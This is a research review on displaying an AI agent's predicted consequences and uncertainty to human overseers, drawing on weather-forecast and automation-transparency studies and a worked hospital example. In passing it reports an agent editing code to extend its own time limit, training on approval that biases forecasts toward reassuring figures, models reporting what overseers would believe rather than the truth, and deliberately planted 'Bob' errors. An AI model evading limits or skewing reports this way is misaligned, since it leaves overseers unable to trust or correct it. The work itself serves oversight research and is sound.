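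The uncertainty displays that Bhaskara describes showed what was uncertain, and sometimes why, but none included a percentage. These experiments therefore support showing a sentence such as "We don't know how long the backup will take to load" more directly than they support showing "12% chance of failure".

### Later experiments

Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have since tested fuller displays with a similar task. Students choose between two vehicles with advice from a program called the Recommender. The fuller display shows how the program calculated each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, including the projected effect of conditions such as rain. When the program makes a mistake, the display contains evidence of it, such as rain that appears on the map but is missing from the calculation.

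In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) report two experiments, with 73 and 88 participants. The program's advice was right 80% of the time. The fuller display did not clearly improve people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment, although in the second they accepted more of the good advice with it.

The researchers' earlier experiments had found a benefit, so they combined the results of all six. On average, the fuller display led people to accept more good advice, decide faster, report a lower workload and trust the program more. But they did not reject more bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general. This is a poor result for an overseer whose main job is to stop bad plans.

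The two new experiments don't directly contradict Mercado's finding. Their displays showed projected effects but didn't mark what the program was unsure of, and Mercado's participants got most of their advantage in rejecting bad plans from the uncertainty information. The new experiments make it doubtful that predicted consequences alone would give people that advantage, and the evidence that marking uncertainty helps still comes mainly from the older experiments.

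In part of each experiment, the students could also choose whether to open the fuller display. They opened it for 41% of missions on average, and in the second experiment 24% of the students never opened it. In the first experiment, they opened it more often for missions they found difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more money. If an AI agent's interface keeps the details behind a button, overseers might likewise not press it more often when the stakes are higher.

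People may miss bad advice because a recommendation discourages them from examining the information beside it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students, who completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Some also saw the system's calculations, which were sometimes wrong, and had to say after each mission whether the calculations were accurate.

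People given a recommendation were worse at spotting inaccurate calculations, but they chose the right vehicle faster and more often. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. Removing an agent's recommendation would therefore probably make overseers read more carefully without improving their decisions. The researchers did not test the compromise of showing the predictions first and the recommendation afterwards.

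### When an agent states its confidence

Few of these experiments attached a probability to the advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) came close. Its 131 students completed 200 missions each, and about half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers explained meant 90% and 60%. The figures were perfectly calibrated, since in every 100 missions the program was right in 45 of the 50 high-confidence cases and 30 of the 50 lower-confidence ones.

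Even so, people who saw the confidence ratings did no better overall than people who didn't. They rejected 72% of the bad advice, compared with 73%, and their trust and workload were also about the same. They did use the ratings, but only to agree more readily with confident advice:

| Program's stated confidence | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice | Right decisions overall | Right decisions if they had always agreed |
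|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat (60%) | 87% | 74% | 82% | 60% |
| Highly (90%) | 91% | 64% | 88% | 90% |

The last two columns combine the rates with the number of good and bad recommendations. When the program was somewhat confident, people's own checking raised the share of right decisions from 60% to 82%. When it was highly confident, they would have done slightly better by agreeing with it every time.

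Agreeing every time would be sensible if all mistakes were equally harmful, but dangerous if one of the five bad recommendations in 50 could destroy a hospital's records. If the hospital's cost-loss ratio is 2%, a 10% chance of error is five times the threshold for taking precautions. Yet the words "highly confident" made people less likely to catch the error.

This program was a simple decision aid that gave its confidence in a fixed form. Language models, the systems behind most current agents, also convey confidence through their wording. In 2025 Steyvers and colleagues compared how likely language models' answers were to be right with how likely people thought they were. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated their accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match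 the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones.

The wording of doubt also matters. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree less with a language model and answer more accurately. These studies concerned factual questions, but a plan's success also depends on future events, which an overseer may be unable to look up.

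The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Steyvers's participants initially overrated the answers, and the new wording gave them information they lacked. Tatasciore's participants got feedback after every mission and could inspect the vehicles' scores themselves. Stated confidence may help most when people have no other way to judge an answer, but that is also when they are least able to notice that the confidence is misplaced.

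### Systems that simulate an action first

Overseers can see predicted consequences only if some system produces them, and researchers have built agents that do this for their own use. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu et al., 2024) describes WebDreamer, an agent that uses websites. Before the agent clicks anything, a language model briefly describes what each possible click would lead to and scores how much that result would advance the task. The agent then takes the action with the best score. Predicting results first is useful where actually trying an action could complete a purchase.

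WebDreamer's imagined results resemble the members of an ensemble, but it uses them to choose an action rather than to inform a person. The scores measure progress towards the goal, not the probability of harm, so a click that finishes the purchase and also signs the user up for a monthly fee might score well.

Other researchers simulate an agent's tools to find dangerous behaviour before anyone uses the agent. In ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model simulates tools such as an email program, bank account or file system, so the agent can delete files or send money without real consequences. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified could happen with real tools. If an overseer saw these failures as warnings, about three in ten would be false alarms by the reviewers' judgement. The percentage also doesn't show how many real failures the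 simulation missed.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system, a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. One proposed use is to check the actions of a separate agent. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the estimate was below a threshold.

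Separating the predictor from the agent would address a problem in the Magentic-UI studies, where the log and the ticks repeated the agent's mistakes. But the two systems could still share errors if they learned from similar data. Someone would also have to define "harm" and choose the threshold, which should depend on the loss, following the cost-loss rule. The 2025 paper set out a design and a research programme, whereas WebDreamer and ToolEmu are working research systems. None of the three papers tested whether people make better decisions about plans when they see the predictions, which is a separate question from whether the predictions are reliable.

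### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Better predictions would help only an overseer who can act on them. Passi and Singh argue that companies and policymakers often treat the user as the safety mechanism without giving users what they need to do that job. Their report, for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

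They begin with the gaps between a user's goal, the agent's plan and what the agent does. Errors can enter at each stage, and an apparent success can hide them. They cite the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI (unrelated to Bengio's proposal). When its experiments exceeded a time limit in testing, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only the finished results might never learn that the agent had tried to get around the time limit.

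According to Passi and Singh, users can oversee an AI agent effectively only if they know what it can and can't do, can observe its actions, have meaningful control over it, and can intervene in time. A pause button provides only a way to intervene, and it is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They add that more reliable agents can be harder to supervise, because people become complacent when failures are rare. The user may also take the blame for a failure that other people's design choices made likely.

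They would therefore have builders make it easier to trace a result back to the actions that produced it, and to set limits before the agent starts. The organisations that deploy agents would give overseers time, training and authority, investigate incidents, and add checks beyond the individual user.

The experiments support much of this argument. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, even though they knew their only task was to look for errors. People with other work to do would probably miss more. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so adding a person doesn't automatically improve a decision.

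The best reply to Passi and Singh is that the user knows things nobody else does. In the first Magentic-UI study, people added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and one was satisfied with five of the six recipes. No builder or auditor could have known that five were enough. Imperfect checking also helps, since catching 13 of 24 errors is much better than catching none. These points show that the user's approval has value, but they don't justify making it the only safeguard. Passi and Singh don't claim that this approval is worthless, and they accept that agents will always need human oversight.

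Extra checks also have limits. If a user and a second reviewer each catch 54% of errors independently, together they catch about 79%. But if both read the same faulty log, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second review will add much less. Each check also takes time, so an agent that needs two approvals for every action may not save any work.

How much control reviewers have matters as much as how many of them there are. Several participants who used Magentic-UI wanted to respond to its permission prompts by proposing an alternative, not just accepting or rejecting the action. An overseer at the hospital might see an accurate 4% chance of losing the patient records and know that a $6,000 backup copy would be worth making. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the overseer can't ask for the copy and has to either take the risk or abandon the transfer.

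## Where the comparison between a storm and an AI plan holds and fails

Even an overseer who could ask for the backup copy would depend on the 4% figure being right and on reading it correctly. The case for using weather research to design that overseer's screen is an argument by analogy:

1. People misread displays of uncertain outcomes in known ways.
2. These errors come from the display and the reader, not from the weather.
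3. Overseers of AI plans will see similar displays.
4. Designers should therefore expect the same errors and try the same remedies.

Surveys and experiments support the premise that people misread forecast displays, although the size of each error varies with how researchers ask about it. The premise that overseers will see similar displays for AI plans is a guess, because today's agents mostly show steps and permission requests. The claim that the errors have nothing to do with the weather needs evidence from other subjects.

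### Misreadings outside the weather

Some of that evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Australian researchers combined several models into an ensemble and sent governments 152 weekly reports. Their charts showed the likely number of cases as shaded bands. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that drawing a few randomly chosen forecasts over the bands helped stop readers from mistaking the bands' edges for predicted paths of the case count. That mistake is the deterministic construal error, occurring outside weather forecasting. The evidence is informal because the researchers refined the charts by talking to officials and lacked the capacity for formal tests.

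Published psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers have also misinterpreted confidence intervals, according to research cited in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022). A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers have estimated an average, whereas a prediction interval shows where a single outcome is likely to fall. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) cites an experiment in which people who saw confidence intervals overestimated the size of an effect, compared with people who saw prediction intervals.

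This confusion could be especially harmful with AI plans because simulations are easy to repeat many times. Suppose the length of the outage from a database transfer varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two hours. After 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average length extends about 24 minutes either way, and after 10,000 runs it extends about two minutes. But the hospital will have only one outage, and the 95% range for its length is still about four hours either way. An overseer who saw the two-minute interval could think the system had predicted the length of the outage almost exactly.

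Other errors depend on what is being forecast. People are unlikely to look for a daily high and low in a chart of outages, or to read the width of its uncertainty band as the size of a storm. They will probably still mistake uncertainty for a definite quantity when they look at forecasts for AI plans, but the quantity will differ.

Remedies for misreading forecasts are less certain to carry over to AI plans than the errors themselves. Earlier research cited by Zou and colleagues suggests that how well a display works depends on its purpose, the task and the users. In the first of Padilla's COVID-19 experiments, 1,200 Californians rated the pandemic's risks on seven-point scales before and after seeing one of 16 charts of the same deaths. Seeing lines from all the available models raised the average rating by 0.14 points, while seeing a 50% band left it almost unchanged. The ratings don't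 show which group understood the forecast better.

The choice of vertical axis mattered more. Charts of total deaths to date, which can only rise or level off, increased people's estimates of the risk, while charts of weekly deaths, which were falling at the time, had little effect. The designer of a chart for an AI plan would face the same choice between a running total of failures and an hourly count, with no guidance from research on hurricane maps.

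### Readers who review many plans

Most participants in the weather experiments were students or members of the public, whereas an overseer might have training and review hundreds of plans. This is a good reason not to assume that overseers would make errors at the same rate. For example, the share of hospital administrators who would misread a chart of outages could be very different from the 36% of participants who misread the temperature bracket.

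Experience and training don't always prevent people from misreading forecasts. A third of the professional forecasters in one study misread a map of rain probabilities, and Padilla's COVID-19 paper cites evidence that people can keep misreading the hurricane cone as a growing storm even after training. Practice did help in some cases. European flood forecasters, for example, said they understood an ensemble better as they worked through more examples.

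But practice corrects a misreading only if the reader finds out about it. Suppose an overseer takes "12% chance of failure" to mean that 12% of the records will fail to load, and approves the transfer. If the transfer then works perfectly, the overseer may conclude that the system was too pessimistic and misread the next forecast the same way. Designers could train overseers on old plans and ask them what each forecast meant before revealing the outcome.

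### Consequences missing from the model

A map includes every place where a hurricane could make landfall, but nobody has a complete list of what a new plan might affect. A database transfer, for example, could affect patients' privacy, staff workloads, billing and a laboratory that nobody remembered was using the old system. The hurricane cone leaves out storm surge, but forecasters know about surge and warn of it separately.

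Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), define a side effect as any real change that a plan causes but its goal did not explicitly call for. They discuss planning models, which describe the possible states of the world and how each action changes them. People have often written these models by hand along with the goals, and doing so made them think about what could change. When a computer learns the model from data, the person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains.

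Their examples include a robot that has to move somewhere and could break a vase on the way. The plan might include this accident for several reasons:

| What went wrong | What could help |
|---|---|
| The model can predict the broken vase, but the person never thought to forbid it | Show the overseer every predicted change, not just progress towards the goal |
| The model has no way to represent a vase | Add vases to the model, or ask someone who knows the room |
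| The model represents the vase but wrongly treats breaking it as impossible | Test the model against real events |
| The person expected the robot to use common sense | State the limits explicitly |

If the model can't represent the vase, or treats breaking it as impossible, neither more simulated runs nor a better chart will reveal the danger.

Learned models might also reveal side effects that people overlook, because some will have very large vocabularies. Klassen and colleagues describe a simulated robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal mentions only the factory, but the model records which squares have oil. A planning program can therefore look for a route that leaves the animals' paths open, or have the truck clean up a few squares. The example shows what a program could do with a rich enough model, but researchers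 wrote this one by hand, so it doesn't show that learned models are rich enough yet.

People can sometimes account for consequences that the model leaves out. Klassen and colleagues point out that a user who chooses among several different plans may avoid a side effect the model can't represent, although comparing plans takes more work. For example, a nurse might reject a Saturday transfer because the laboratory sends urgent results that night, even if no forecast covers the laboratory. As with the cone, a forecast of one danger is no evidence about the others, and this applies even more strongly to plans. A display could list the kinds of consequences the model covers, so that an overseer doesn't mistake the lack of a forecast about billing for a prediction that billing will be fine.

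### Forecasts that nobody scores

Meteorologists can check their forecasts against the weather thousands of times a year, but a hospital may replace its database only once in a decade. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of losing records during the transfer at 4% when it is really 8%. Even if the hospital could carry out 25 such transfers, there would be a 12% chance that none of them lost any records, compared with 36% if the system's estimate were right. 25 transfers without a loss would therefore be only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

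Rejected plans cause a different problem, because nobody finds out whether they would have failed. Suppose the system gives each of 100 plans a 10% chance of failure, and ten would fail if carried out. A skilled overseer rejects 40 plans, including seven of those ten. Three of the 60 approved plans fail, or 5%, so the system appears to overstate the danger. If its developers therefore halved its probabilities, it would understate the risk of the next plan that nobody had screened. Running some rejected plans on a test copy of the database would supply some of the missing evidence.

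Forecasting an AI plan's consequences can also change them. If an overseer sees a 4% risk and adds a backup copy, the outcome no longer tests the forecast for the original plan. Hurricane forecasters don't have this problem, because evacuating a town doesn't affect the storm.

The Australian COVID-19 team scored its forecasts on the assumption that existing policies would continue, but governments sometimes changed policy after seeing them. If case numbers then differed from a forecast in a way that matched the new policy's likely effect, the team counted the forecast as a success. That is reasonable when a lockdown has clearly reduced infections, but it also gives forecasters an easy excuse for a bad prediction. The team's reports also plotted earlier forecasts against the latest data, which helped officials judge how far to trust the new ones. An overseer who approves many similar plans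 could use a chart like that, but a one-off plan may have no earlier forecasts to plot.

### How well AI forecasts score

AI forecasts of public events are much easier to check. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website, in which ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. They still did better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. A larger ensemble of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

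The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from people with exceptional forecasting records, although the comparison relies on human forecasts collected in 2024.

These results are strong evidence that AI predictions can be checked. But predicting the results of one's own plan differs from predicting an event in the news, because it requires knowing what would happen under each possible action. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) explain in *ForecastBench-Sim* that researchers usually can't score such predictions because only one version of history happens. They therefore use Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. They copy a saved game, make a change such as adding 500 gold to one civilisation's treasury, and continue the game to see what follows.

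*CivWorldBench* (2026) uses a similar method, but also reruns the unedited game and makes a placebo edit that should have almost no effect. These controls are useful because reloading or editing a game can change its random numbers, so two versions may diverge by luck.

For each treasury in the Freeciv questions, the model gave a low estimate that the real amount should have fallen below only 10% of the time. In one analysis of forecasts for 180 turns ahead or more, the real amount fell below that estimate about half the time. Freeciv is much simpler than a hospital, and Lee and colleagues don't regard it as a substitute for real-world tests. Still, a system could do well on average and badly underestimate the worst outcomes, which are often what an overseer most needs to know about.

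Local records can improve predictions about actions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), language models predicted how much untried changes would improve an AI system, and researchers compared the predictions with the measured gains. Records of earlier experiments in the same setting made the predictions more accurate in all five settings tested. For the hospital, this suggests giving the system the results of previous transfers there, including the failures.

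### The best-looking plan

Nobody chooses a storm by its forecast, but an AI system may draft ten plans, predict the results of each and recommend the one with the best prediction. That prediction will usually be too good, even if the system's predictions are not too optimistic on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this selection error.

Suppose all ten plans would cause a ten-hour outage, and the system's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two hours. Some predictions will be too high and others too low. The system recommends the plan with the lowest, which on average is about 1.5 standard deviations too low. The overseer therefore sees a prediction of about seven hours and gets an outage of ten. The error grows with the number of plans:

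| Equally good plans considered | Average error of the best prediction (standard deviations) | Average predicted outage (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that unbiased predictions can't underrate the recommended plan on average. The recommended plan's prediction is at least as good as the truly best plan's, but its real result is no better, so it is overrated by at least as much as the truly best plan. With unbiased predictions, the truly best plan's average overrating is zero, so the recommended plan's is zero or more.

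The bias is largest when all ten plans are equally good. If one plan is much better than the others, the system will usually recommend it on merit, and less of its apparent advantage will be luck. But a wider gap between plans reduces the bias less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The highest-rated option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not 0.22 as in the original paper, and it is the best option only 73% of the time.

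Shared errors reduce the bias toward optimism. If all ten predictions rely on the same wrong estimate of network speed, that mistake doesn't favour any one plan. The recommended plan's forecast can still be badly wrong, but it is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

When all the predictions are equally reliable, the plan with the best prediction is still the best bet despite selection error, but the overseer should expect less from it than predicted. The choice can change when some predictions are less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine could be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them is 60. That label is probably high partly by luck, so the box marked 50 is the better choice. The other nine boxes each held 45 coins.

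Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each prediction with what was already known about such options. If both the errors and the plans' true results follow bell curves, the revised prediction is

m + w × (prediction − m), where w = t² / (t² + s²).

Here m is the average result for plans of this kind, t is the standard deviation of their true results, and s is the standard deviation of the prediction errors. If m is ten hours and both t and s are two hours, then w is one half, and a prediction of seven hours becomes 8.5 hours. Ben-Haim notes that it is hard to know where to get these figures. Earlier transfers could supply them for a routine plan but not for a new kind of plan.

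A simpler check is to make a fresh prediction for the recommended plan alone. Because this prediction played no part in the choice, its random errors don't favour the plan. But if the simulator always underestimates the same step, it will do so again. A separate predictor might not make the same mistake. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) describes a design in which a language model proposes measures against an epidemic and a separate model simulates their effects.

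Separating the two doesn't remove selection error. If the proposer submits 1,000 plans and passes on the one with the best simulated result, that result will be too optimistic for the same reason as before. An overseer should therefore know how many plans the system considered, which a hurricane map never needed to show.

### When training rewards approval

Selection error comes from chance, but training could also bias a system's forecasts. Suppose developers reward a system whenever an overseer approves its plan. For the same transfer, the system sometimes reports a 4% chance of lost records and sometimes 1%. If overseers approve the plan more often when they see 1%, training will make that report more common, although the transfer is no safer. Training could also favour displays that people misread as reassuring, such as a chart with too few runs to include a disaster.

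The weather research offers little protection against dishonest forecasts. The display experiments generally assumed that the forecaster was trying to be accurate, although weather agencies may also worry about blame and false alarms. Stating exactly what "1%" refers to makes an honest forecast more useful, but it also makes a false forecast more convincing.

Developers could instead reward the predictor for accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 4%, a system that reports 4% will average 0.0384, while one that reports 1% will average 0.0393. The honest report scores better by only 0.0009, so even a small reward for approval could outweigh the difference. A measure that penalised overconfidence about rare disasters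 more heavily would help, but it would still need outcomes to compare the predictions with.

Sometimes nobody can tell what the outcome of an AI plan was. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The system might contain information about the theft because that helps it predict later events. The problem is how to train it to report this information.

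Rewarding answers that people judge to be correct might not teach a model to answer honestly. The model could learn to report what it has worked out about the diamond, or what a person would conclude from the video. The two behaviors produce the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases can't determine which one the model learns. The answers differ when the video misleads people, which is when an honest answer matters most. At the hospital, the equivalent would be a monitoring page that shows every record as present after some of the files have become unreadable.

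Researchers have since tried to read such information from a model's internal activity instead of its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to look for the correct answers inside the models. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging, but the researchers created the errors and knew the right answers. An overseer judging a new plan may have no correct answers with which to train or test a probe.

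### A forecast for each option

A resident can leave before a hurricane but can't change its path, so one forecast of the track serves everyone. An overseer can change the plan, and each change may alter the outcome, so the overseer needs a separate forecast for each option, such as carrying out the transfer as proposed, making a backup copy first, or waiting a month. The overseer also needs a forecast for rejecting the plan, because the old database might fail.

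Past records can be misleading about the effects of an action. Suppose a hospital lost data in six of 100 transfers with a backup copy and in two of 100 without one. Staff may have made copies only before the riskiest transfers, so the difference wouldn't show that copying causes losses. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example from negotiation. People may make concessions when they already expect a deal, so a model trained on recorded conversations can learn that concessions precede agreement without learning whether a concession would help. To find out whether an action helps, researchers have to assign it, ideally at random, and compare the response with the forecast.

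In a sample of 113 works on predicting how others think and act, Jiang and Wang found only two whose main test compared a forecast with a real person's response to an assigned action. A separate check of 25 works on language models found no such experiment. The sample may not represent the whole field, but the scarcity of tests is a reason for caution about plans whose success depends on how patients or staff react.

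A system can also predict the original plan well and the alternatives badly. In *ActTime*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared eight forecasting methods on simulations of building energy use, traffic signals, greenhouses and inventories. They tested how well each method predicted what happened, predicted the effects of different actions, and ranked those actions. In 17.8% of comparisons between two methods, the one that was better at predicting what happened was worse at predicting the effects of actions. In 28.4%, the one that was better at predicting effects was worse at ranking actions. If the abilities were unrelated, both figures would be about 50%, so a good record on completed plans is useful but incomplete evidence that a system can predict and rank the alternatives.

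The decision depends on the difference between the options. Suppose the true chance of a $300,000 loss is 4% without a backup copy and 1% with one. The copy reduces the expected loss by 0.03 × $300,000, or $9,000, so it is worth its $6,000 cost. If the system overstates both risks by three percentage points, it will report 7% and 4%, and the overseer will still make the right choice. If it instead reports 2% and 3%, each figure is only two points off, but the copy appears to increase the risk.

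Simulating both options under the same conditions would make such reversals less likely. If a network fault occurs in the third hour of one run, the matching run with a backup copy should have the same fault. Otherwise, one option could look safer just because its runs happened to include fewer network faults.

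## A worked display of one plan's predicted consequences

Suppose an AI agent proposes moving a hospital's appointment records to a new booking system over a weekend, and simulates the move 50 times. In 41 runs, the booking system is down for less than two hours. In six runs, it is down for two to eight hours. In the other three, it is down for less than an hour, but 500 of the hospital's 25,000 future bookings are lost. This example and its numbers are invented.

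### The same runs drawn three ways

The agent could summarise the runs as a band of likely downtime, from 20 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. The band covers the middle 80% of runs, so it leaves out the five longest outages, one of which lasts almost eight hours. Surveys about the hurricane cone suggest that some overseers would treat the top of the band as the worst case. Laboratory experiments with the temperature bracket suggest that others would read the two ends as definite quantities, perhaps the downtime on Saturday and on Sunday.

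Worse, even to a careful reader of the band, the three runs that lose bookings look like successes, because the chart shows only downtime and their outages are short.

The agent could instead draw 50 timelines, each showing the share of bookings that staff can open from Friday evening to Monday morning. Most lines drop to zero and soon return to 100%. The three bad ones level off at 98%, where they are hard to see. If a designer reduced the clutter by drawing only nine lines, chosen at random, there would be a 54% chance that none of the three appeared.

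An overseer who did notice one of these lines might give too much weight to its details, such as which clinic lost its bookings. Students in the oil-rig experiments made the same mistake with a single hurricane track.

A table can count defined outcomes and put the alternatives side by side. Here the safeguard is a frozen copy of the old system, plus extra staff who take several hours to restore missing bookings from it. The rehearsal is a trial move on a copy of the database. It reveals the fault in two of the three bad runs, and in those two the hospital then uses the safeguard for the real move.

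| Outcome in 50 simulated runs | Move as proposed | Move with the safeguard | Rehearse, then move in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two hours of downtime, no bookings lost | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Two to eight hours of downtime, no bookings lost | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Bookings lost | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The surveys about rain forecasts suggest that some people would misread "3 in 50" as meaning that the hospital will lose 6% of its bookings. The paid experiments with icy roads suggest that others would understand the figure but dismiss a 6% chance as too small to act on.

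### Whether the safeguard pays

The safeguard costs $10,000 and prevents a loss of $250,000, so by the cost-loss rule it is worth using when the chance of that loss is above 4%. The chance estimated from the simulations is 3 in 50, or 6%. Without the safeguard, the hospital would lose an average of $15,000 (0.06 × $250,000), so the safeguard saves an average of $5,000 after its $10,000 cost.

Three losses in 50 runs is a small sample. The 95% interval for the chance of a loss runs from roughly 1% to 17%, which includes the 4% threshold. Even with evidence this weak, the overseer has to choose between buying the safeguard and going without it. If the chance is really 1%, buying the safeguard wastes $7,500 on average. If it is 17%, going without it costs an extra $32,500 on average. The best estimate, 6%, is above the threshold, and wrongly leaving the safeguard out would cost more than wrongly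 buying it.

Suppose the agent runs 500 simulations and 30 of them end in lost bookings. The estimate is still 6%, but the interval shrinks to about 4.1% to 8.5%, just above the threshold. With 3,000 losses in 50,000 runs, the interval would be 5.8% to 6.2%.

More runs reduce only the sampling error. Suppose one move in 20 encounters an old laboratory program that the simulator doesn't include, and half of those moves lose bookings. The real chance is then 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 50%, or 8.2%, but the estimate from the 50,000 runs is still 6%, with very little sampling error. The simulator could also overestimate the chance. If it used an outdated version of the transfer software, with a bug that the developers have since fixed, the real chance might be 2%. Extra runs would then make the hospital more confident about buying a safeguard it didn't need.

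Waiting could be better than either choice. Suppose the rehearsal and the four-week delay together cost $3,000. There is a 4% chance that the rehearsal reveals a fault and the hospital pays for the safeguard, which adds an average of $400. There is a 2% chance that the rehearsal misses a fault and the hospital loses the bookings, which adds an average of $5,000. The average total is $8,400, compared with $10,000 for using the safeguard now and $15,000 for moving without it. This ignores the cost of downtime and assumes that the old system will last another four weeks. The display should also forecast whether it will.

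The rehearsal also lets the hospital make mistakes without doing harm, because they happen on a copy. This is similar to being able to undo an action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, that ability was one of the things software practitioners cared about when deciding what to let agents do.

### What the display needs

The hospital case suggests that a usable display should contain seven things. The last column shows whether researchers have tested each one with people overseeing AI, only with people reading weather or climate forecasts, or not at all.

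| Content | Example for the hospital | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the event | "Bookings lost" means that staff can't recover at least 500 future appointments by Monday morning | Weather only |
| Counts out of a stated total | 3 of 50 simulated runs | Weather only |
| Rare, severe outcomes | Lost bookings have their own row, even when the count is zero | Weather only |
| What the simulator leaves out | No run includes the laboratory's old program | AI overseers, in a related form |
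| The simulator's past record | For 200 moves at other hospitals, it predicted 12 losses, and 11 happened | Untested |
| Who made the prediction | The agent that wrote the plan also simulated it, after considering 20 plans | Untested |
| The option to wait | Rehearse for $3,000 and move in four weeks | Untested |

Students in the icy-road experiments did about equally well with percentages and with counts out of 100. The hospital uses counts because they show how much evidence there is, whereas "6%" could mean 3 of 50 or 30 of 500.

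Severe outcomes need their own row because a conventional cut-off can hide them. The National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026) uses the phrase "reasonable worst-case scenario" for a flood map that shows the water level with a 10% chance of being exceeded at each place. If the hospital used the same cut-off, its reasonable worst case would leave out lost bookings, which have only a 6% chance. A count of zero also needs care, because an outcome that never occurs in 50 runs could still have a chance of almost 6%.

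In the unmanned-vehicle experiment, marking uncertain inputs such as fog helped people reject bad plans. Nobody seems to have tested whether listing the consequences that a simulation doesn't cover would help too.

The simulator's track record could change the hospital's decision. If the simulator had predicted 12 losses and only six had happened, the hospital might reasonably halve the 6% estimate to 3%, and the safeguard would no longer be worth its cost. Developers can build such a record by saving each forecast before the change takes effect and scoring it afterwards, as *Software World Models* (2026) proposes for changes to software. European flood forecasters asked for this kind of record, but that doesn't show it would improve their decisions.

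There are good reasons to say who made the prediction. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate whether agents built on the same model would complete 100 programming tasks. Agents using Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the finished code and on average gave it a 77% chance of being correct, but only 22% of it was correct. Predictions were also mostly wrong when different models agreed. When three models made predictions before the work began, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told the models to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

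Those models are now about a year old, and training can improve such predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for predicting the outcomes of its attempts at simulated tasks. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The model mostly learned which tasks it tended to fail, and was worse at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. A similarly trained agent might correctly warn the hospital that moves of this kind are risky without being able to tell whether this weekend's move will go wrong.

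### A consequence in one sentence

The closest test of the whole idea with people overseeing AI concerns a different kind of harm. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

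The proposed display puts the consequence in a short statement above the approval button. In this case, the user would read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

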